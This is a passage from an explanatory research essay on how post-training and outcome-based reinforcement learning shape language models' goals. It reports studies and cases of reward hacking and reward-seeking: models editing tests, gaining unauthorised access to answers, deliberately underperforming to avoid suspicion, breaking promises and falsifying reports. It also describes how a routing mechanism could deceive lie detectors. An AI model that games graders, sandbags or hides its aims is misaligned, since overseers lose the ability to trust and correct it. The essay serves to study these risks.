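When the researchers added the direction to the activity of two base models, the models wrote more often as therapists and consultants, and less often about religious purposes. This shows that the direction already had a function in the base models, though the researchers had to extract it from the post-trained versions. The direction seems to have become associated with being an AI later, in post-training.

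*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar continuity for emotion, which probes could detect in the internal activity of both base and tuned models. But post-training can strengthen the effects of some persona attributes and weaken those of others. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much a prompted persona changes a model's answers before and after training. The effects mostly kept their direction, but their average size after training ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times the base model's. In the model OLMo-3, fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of personal attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks.

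### Where the goals could be

Even if the Assistant is a character from pretraining, it may not be the only thing in the system that pursues goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities and say they don't know which is right.

The operating system view, at one end, extends the simulator view to post-trained models. In this view, the model runs the Assistant as a computer runs a program, and every goal belongs to a character. The view is compatible with small additions, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, as long as they don't amount to a new agent.

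The masked shoggoth is at the other end. It is named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, which AI researchers often draw wearing a smiling mask. In this view, the model itself is an agent with alien goals, and it plays the Assistant only because that serves them. It might stop playing the Assistant in an unfamiliar situation, so we couldn't predict its behaviour by studying the Assistant. The masked shoggoth resembles the instrumental predictor, except that post-training could have created the shoggoth.

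The router view, which lies between the two, is that post-training might add a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks. Suppose a developer rewards a model for keeping users engaged. The model could learn to estimate whether the user is getting bored and, if so, switch to another character. Say it has a comedian, a historian and a sports coach, and each user likes just one of them. After each reply, a user continues with a probability of 0.9 if they like the character and 0.5 if they don't. If the model picks one character at random and keeps it throughout, a user sends 3.7 more messages on average. If it instead follows each reply from a disliked character by switching to one it hasn't tried, the average is 5.7.

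The system keeps the user talking, and if one character fails to do this, it tries another, so it meets the test of reaching the same outcome by a different route. None of the three characters wants to keep the user talking. The comedian wants to be funny and the historian wants to explain the past, so questioning them about their motives would not reveal what the system is doing.

A router can also deceive without any character telling a lie. In another example from Marks and colleagues, a developer trains a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a knowledgeable character who lies, or it could route questions about those Olympics to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know. A lie detector that looks for signs of a dishonest character might miss the second method.

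Marks and colleagues expect such a router to be much less sophisticated than the characters and to have an aim that is predictable from the training. They think it might stop working in unfamiliar situations and could act only through a character.

They give two reasons for thinking that characters account for most of an assistant's agency. The first is that pretraining has already produced a flexible ability to simulate people pursuing goals, and adapting that ability is probably easier for gradient descent than building another, much as evolution adapted one pattern of forelimb bones into wings and flippers. The second is that developers mostly train assistants to do things that a helpful, knowledgeable person might do. However, networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone, so training can create goal-directed behaviour without any human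 characters to draw on. The evidence on how much post-training teaches is also mixed. Language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to have gained a new skill.

### The coin-flip test

Marks and colleagues looked for preferences outside the Assistant's own lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who is flipping a coin to decide which of two tasks to give it. Heads means calculating the probability of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, and tails means writing a program that calculates how to poison a city's water supply most effectively. Earlier tests had shown that the first task was among Claude's most preferred and the second among its least preferred. The message ends just before the user reports the result, and the model has to continue it.

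Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time, "tails" 1% of the time, and other words the rest of the time. To test for a bias toward the word "heads", the researchers paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones, and tried each pair with heads and tails assigned both ways, for 50 versions. Of the probability given to heads or tails, the post-trained model put substantially more on the outcome it preferred, while its base model typically put near 50% on each.

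This result rules out the strictest version of the operating system view, which holds that a post-trained model is still a pure predictor and that only its picture of the Assistant has changed. Such a model would write the user's words as a user would, so the Assistant's preferences wouldn't affect how it predicts a fair coin flip. The base model gave even odds, so this preference came from post-training.

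It is much less clear what the model is doing instead. On the shoggoth view, the model itself has acquired preferences that match the Assistant's, and these affect what it writes whichever character is speaking. On a looser operating system view, the result is leakage, meaning that training made the Assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues also suggest that the model may have learned to tell stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would like. They don't offer a separate account for the router view, though a router might have selected the Assistant to write the user's line.

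Some of the effect could also arise simply because the model learned to avoid words associated with harmful text. In the printed example, "tails" appears in the prompt next to the request about poison, so such a model would avoid it without looking ahead to the task. Murphy and Megan had the same difficulty when they asked GPT-3 models to choose between toxic and friendly options. Repeating the experiment with dull tasks instead of harmful ones would help test this explanation. Researchers could also use a prompt to give the Assistant different tastes. If the coin flips then matched the new tastes, the preference would probably belong to the character, whereas if they still matched the old ones, it would look more like the model's own.

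Other tests outside conversations give mixed evidence about whether an agent is hidden behind the Assistant. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the words as part of a data file and continued the file, as a base model might. A hidden agent could have shown itself here, but there was no sign of one. But when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document on making a biological weapon, it changed the subject every time, although no Assistant was speaking. The model may have been pursuing a goal of its own, but a content filter or leakage from the Assistant could explain the result equally well.

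### What only the post-trained model contains

If post-training builds anything new, it should leave traces that the base model lacks. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) looks for such traces by comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. It uses a crosscoder, which describes both models' activity with one shared list of features. A feature that helps to describe only the chat model's activity may be something post-training added.

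An earlier version of the tool overcounted the features specific to the chat model. It penalised every use of a feature, so it could drop one from the description of the base model because the feature was weaker there. It could also describe the same concept with different features in the two models, which made a shared concept look new. Minder and colleagues changed the tool's training method to avoid these errors and still found features specific to the chat model. Some respond to false information or to personal questions, and several are involved in refusing requests.

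Marks and colleagues put the share of these features at under 1%. This supports the view that post-training mostly reuses what pretraining learned, although reused features may also be easier to recognise. But a small share of features can have a large effect on behaviour. A mechanism for refusing requests changes what an assistant does in many conversations, and a router that detected boredom might need only a few new features. Gemma 2 2B is also a small model, and large-scale reinforcement learning gives a network far more opportunity to develop something that no character in its training text would have had.

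## What reinforcement learning on outcomes adds

Suppose a model is fixing a bug and can either run the tests first or start editing right away. Pretraining on records of programmers teaches it how often programmers do each. In reinforcement learning on outcomes, the model attempts the fix itself, a program checks whether the bug is gone, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. Because this training depends on the consequences of the model's choices, it can reward steering toward an outcome.

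### How a result reaches an earlier choice

The model draws each attempt from its own probabilities, and its commands change real files. Once the grader has scored the result, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

(score − average score) × gradient of log(probability of the attempt)

Pretraining raises the log probability of text from documents. Reinforcement learning on outcomes applies the same kind of update to text the model wrote, multiplied by a number that depends on what happened afterwards. If an attempt beats the average, all its tokens tend to become more probable, including an early one that was useful only because of what it made possible later.

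A simple version of this even uses the ordinary prediction loss. The model makes many attempts, a program discards the failures, and the model learns to predict the attempts that remain. Suppose it has learned from records to run the tests first 20% of the time, and that it fixes the bug in 60% of the attempts where it does so and 30% of the others. Among the successful attempts, the share that began with the tests is

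(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.33

After three more rounds, the share is 0.8. Without the filter it would stay at 0.2, because a model that learns from all its own text only confirms its existing habits. The loss formula alone therefore doesn't determine whether training is consequence-blind. It also matters who wrote the text and whether anything selected it for its effects. (In reinforcement pre-training, the only effect that counts is a better prediction of a fixed document.)

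Networks have learned chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone, so goal-directed skill doesn't require pretraining on prediction. But pretraining gives a language model a far better starting point than the random moves those networks began with.

Rewarding an outcome doesn't guarantee that the model will aim at it. The maze network, for example, ran past the cheese to the corner. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines more than 100 sequences of training tasks and notes that agents often pursue unintended goals in unfamiliar environments. Developers can also score the reasoning that led to an outcome. A comment on *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* suggests rewarding a good result only if the reasoning behind it was acceptable.

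### Aiming at the grade

A model scored by tests can raise its score by writing working code or by editing the tests. Getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend is called reward hacking, and it can be a mere habit, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped. Reward-seeking is a broader tendency to choose outputs because the model expects them to be graded highly, regardless of what users or developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a version of OpenAI's o3. A user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave an even number.

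They also collect evidence from other companies' models. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In Claude Fable 5, probes showed that the model's internal activity differed between environments that were easy to exploit and those that weren't, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model's activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This result is more informative than anything the model writes about graders because it shows that the representation affects the model's behaviour.

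A model might value a high grade for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds that training could equally favour several similar motives. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also from Redwood, describes the score-chasing of current models as still somewhat incoherent, so we should hesitate to attribute a single settled aim to them.

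Ordinary tests can't easily detect reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research (an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour) and OpenAI got round this problem by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader. They trained each copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers, using the ordinary next-token loss. They didn't state the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or realise that it was being tested. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI responding to it, so the model couldn't simply imitate an AI it had read about.

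A belief about the grader alone turned out not to be enough. Suppose a model reads that graders like list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and starts to use them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, and concluded that the leadership must agree with the law. The researchers therefore set two parties against each other and measured

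gap = (use of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops) − (use of comprehensions when the grader wants loops and users want them)

The gap is positive for a model that sides with the grader, negative for one that sides with users, and zero for one that ignores both.

They applied this to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They used three questions of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an imaginary European law. They fine-tuned 36 models from each version of o3 to cover every pairing of parties in both directions on each question. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whichever party opposed it. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little,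 so the models had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The shift towards the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

The researchers then tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise its supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete a coding task. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and another set said the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

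| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern. The late version broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewarded finishing, but reading that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. One explanation is that reinforcement learning had already taught the late version to expect credit for finishing tasks.

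To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured party every time. On the other three tests, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think this version had learned its intended preference least well, and the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader.

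The experiment comes close to a direct test for a goal. Changing the model's belief about what earns approval redirected its behaviour, just as changing the maze network's record of where the cheese was redirected its moves. But a model could pass this test by following a simple rule, such as using whatever style graders are said to like. To show that the model was pursuing approval, researchers would also have to block one way of getting approval and see whether the model found another.

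The trend also comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers considered other explanations, such as later versions learning the documents better, and concluded that none accounted for the trend. But they did not compare the models broadly before and after the fine-tuning, which may have changed more than the intended beliefs.

In December 2026, the blogger vigji tried to repeat the experiment on the open model Olmo 3, comparing versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). The training that Olmo received may not produce reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough to affect its code. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times, and warn that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.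 For now, there is good evidence that reinforcement learning made o3 more reward-seeking, but not that it does this to models in general.

### When cheating spreads

Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which found that rewarding a model for exploiting its training tasks could make it misbehave in other situations too. This resembles how hostility spread from training on insecure code, except that here the model came up with the bad behaviour itself and a score reinforced it.

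The persona selection model would explain this spread by treating the cheating as evidence about character, since someone who cheats on tests may do other bad things. Alternatively, the trained model may have learned that getting approval is different from doing the task properly, and started to pursue approval. Openly permitting the cheating in the training prompt (inoculation prompting) partly prevents the spread, but both explanations predict this. Cheating with permission is weaker evidence of bad character, and permission also removes the conflict between what the developers ask for and what the grader rewards.

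Questions of coding style separate the two explanations better, because a reward-seeker has a reason to care which quotation marks a grader prefers, while a generally wicked character has no particular reason to. Højmark and colleagues ran their test on two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning until they learned to edit the test files. On comprehensions, the average gap in favour of the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the exploits the models had learned. In gpt-oss-120b at least, learning to cheat seems to have led to a more general interest in pleasing graders, although it could also have changed the model's character.

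Some changes that appear during reinforcement learning are harder to explain. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models was covertly underperforming on some safety research, and that the underperformance had grown during reinforcement learning for reasons the company could not identify.

### How a trait becomes more common

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. A trait can be anything that some of a model's attempts have and others lack. The framework is meant to help developers address the cause of a bad trait instead of punishing its symptoms.

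A separate paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), approaches the subject through the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes. With attempts in place of organisms and scores in place of offspring, its simplest form is

change in a trait's share = covariance of the trait and the score / average score

The covariance is positive when attempts with the trait score better than attempts without it. For the model that fixes bugs, the covariance between running the tests first and succeeding is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.048, and the average score is 0.36. The share of attempts that run the tests first rises by 0.048 / 0.36 ≈ 0.13, from 0.20 to 0.33, as before. This calculation is exact for a model that learns to predict its successful attempts perfectly. In a real network, making one attempt more likely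 also changes the probability of others.

The equation shows how a trait can spread without raising the score. Suppose the model writes cheerful comments in half of the attempts where it runs the tests first and in a tenth of the others. The grader ignores the comments, but after four rounds the share of cheerful attempts has risen from 18% to 42%, because cheerful comments tend to accompany running the tests first, which does raise the score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which the unwanted behaviour itself raises the score. An observer who saw only the rise in cheerfulness might wrongly conclude that the model was using it to score higher.

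Van der Weij and colleagues' framework also predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, even a very rare habit of thinking about reward could become dominant if training was varied enough.

A made-up example shows why variety could matter. Suppose each kind of task has a trick that works only on that kind, and a general strategy works on every kind but starts with a thousandth of the weight of each trick. Each round of training on a task multiplies the weight of any strategy that works on it by 1.1, and there is enough computation for 120 rounds.

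| Kinds of task | Rounds on each | Final share of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60 | 23% |
| 4 | 30 | 84% |
| 12 | 10 | 97% |

Each trick improves only when its own task comes up, while every round strengthens the general strategy.

But variety in the training environments also favours other general strategies over narrow tricks, such as using arithmetic or trying to do what the user wants. Variety by itself doesn't favour reward-seeking over helpfulness, but a grader that makes mistakes does. Suppose a helpful strategy loses credit on the 5% of tasks where the grader is wrong, while a reward-seeking one always gets full credit. If the model repeatedly learns from its rewarded attempts, reward-seeking will grow from 1% of attempts to 63% in 100 rounds. With a perfect grader, it would stay at 1%. Reward-seeking would also lose its advantage if working out what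 the grader would reward made the model fail often enough at the task itself.

Højmark and colleagues followed one run and did not vary the mix of tasks, so their results fit the prediction about variety but don't test it. A proper test would train copies of a model for the same time, some on few kinds of task and others on many, with equally reliable graders.

### Drawing out old abilities or teaching new ones

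A competing view is that reinforcement learning only draws out what the model learned in pretraining. The way training works gives this view some support, because a grader can score only what the model produces. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies the point to motives as well as actions, because training can't reward a way of thinking that the model never tries. When developers penalize the model for moving away from the base model, that also favors behavior learned in pretraining.

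The results from Oh and colleagues' online shop also fit this reading. Post-training made Gemma-4-31B more consistent but narrowed the range of tasks it completed at least once. However, Gemma's post-training involved more than rewards for outcomes.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that they could recover more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning from reinforcement learning with a rank-1 change to the weights. Such a change detects one pattern in a layer's input and adds one pattern to its output. For a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it can be described with 8,192 numbers, compared with almost 17 million for an arbitrary change. It is hard to see how so little could contain a new ability to reason, so the change may mostly make the model use abilities it already had. But it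 could still redirect those abilities towards a new end.

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without a matching improvement in how well it predicts text. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports from OpenAI's internal measurements that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. We can't tell from these scores whether the extra capability was new or already present but unused.

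For long tasks, the distinction becomes less clear. If a task takes 50 steps and a base model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete the task about once in 70,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it will succeed 61% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but for practical purposes the ability to finish the task is new. Once training has made a rare move common, the model can also try moves that build on it and that the base model would almost never have reached. The chess and Go networks went from random play to superhuman play in this way.

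The rival reading is therefore more convincing about the parts of a skill than about the finished skill, and it is also weaker as an account of goals. A base model is trained on text about exams, cheats and AIs that exploit their rewards, so it can probably write a character who tries to please the grader. That would explain how o3 could learn reward-seeking so readily, but not why later versions did more of it. The increase during the run suggests that outcome training turned a possible aim into a common one.

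An experiment could show whether reinforcement learning needs that head start. Researchers would pretrain two similar models, removing text about graders, rewards and cheating on tests from one model's data, and then give both the same reinforcement learning with an occasionally mistaken grader. Tice and colleagues have pretrained models with and without most text about AI, but did not follow this with reinforcement learning on outcomes. To measure reward-seeking, researchers could change which check determines the score, leave evidence of the change among the files, and see whether the model's behaviour changed to match. Invented documents wouldn't work for this measurement, because they would teach the filtered model the missing ideas. Training a third model with its scores shuffled at random among its attempts would show how much of any change in behaviour came from the outcomes and how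 much from further training of any kind.

If reinforcement learning only draws out an existing character, the filtered model should become reward-seeking much later than the unfiltered one, or never. If both became reward-seeking at about the same rate, training on outcomes would have created the aim. If the filtered model started later but caught up, pretraining would have made the aim easier to learn without being necessary for it.
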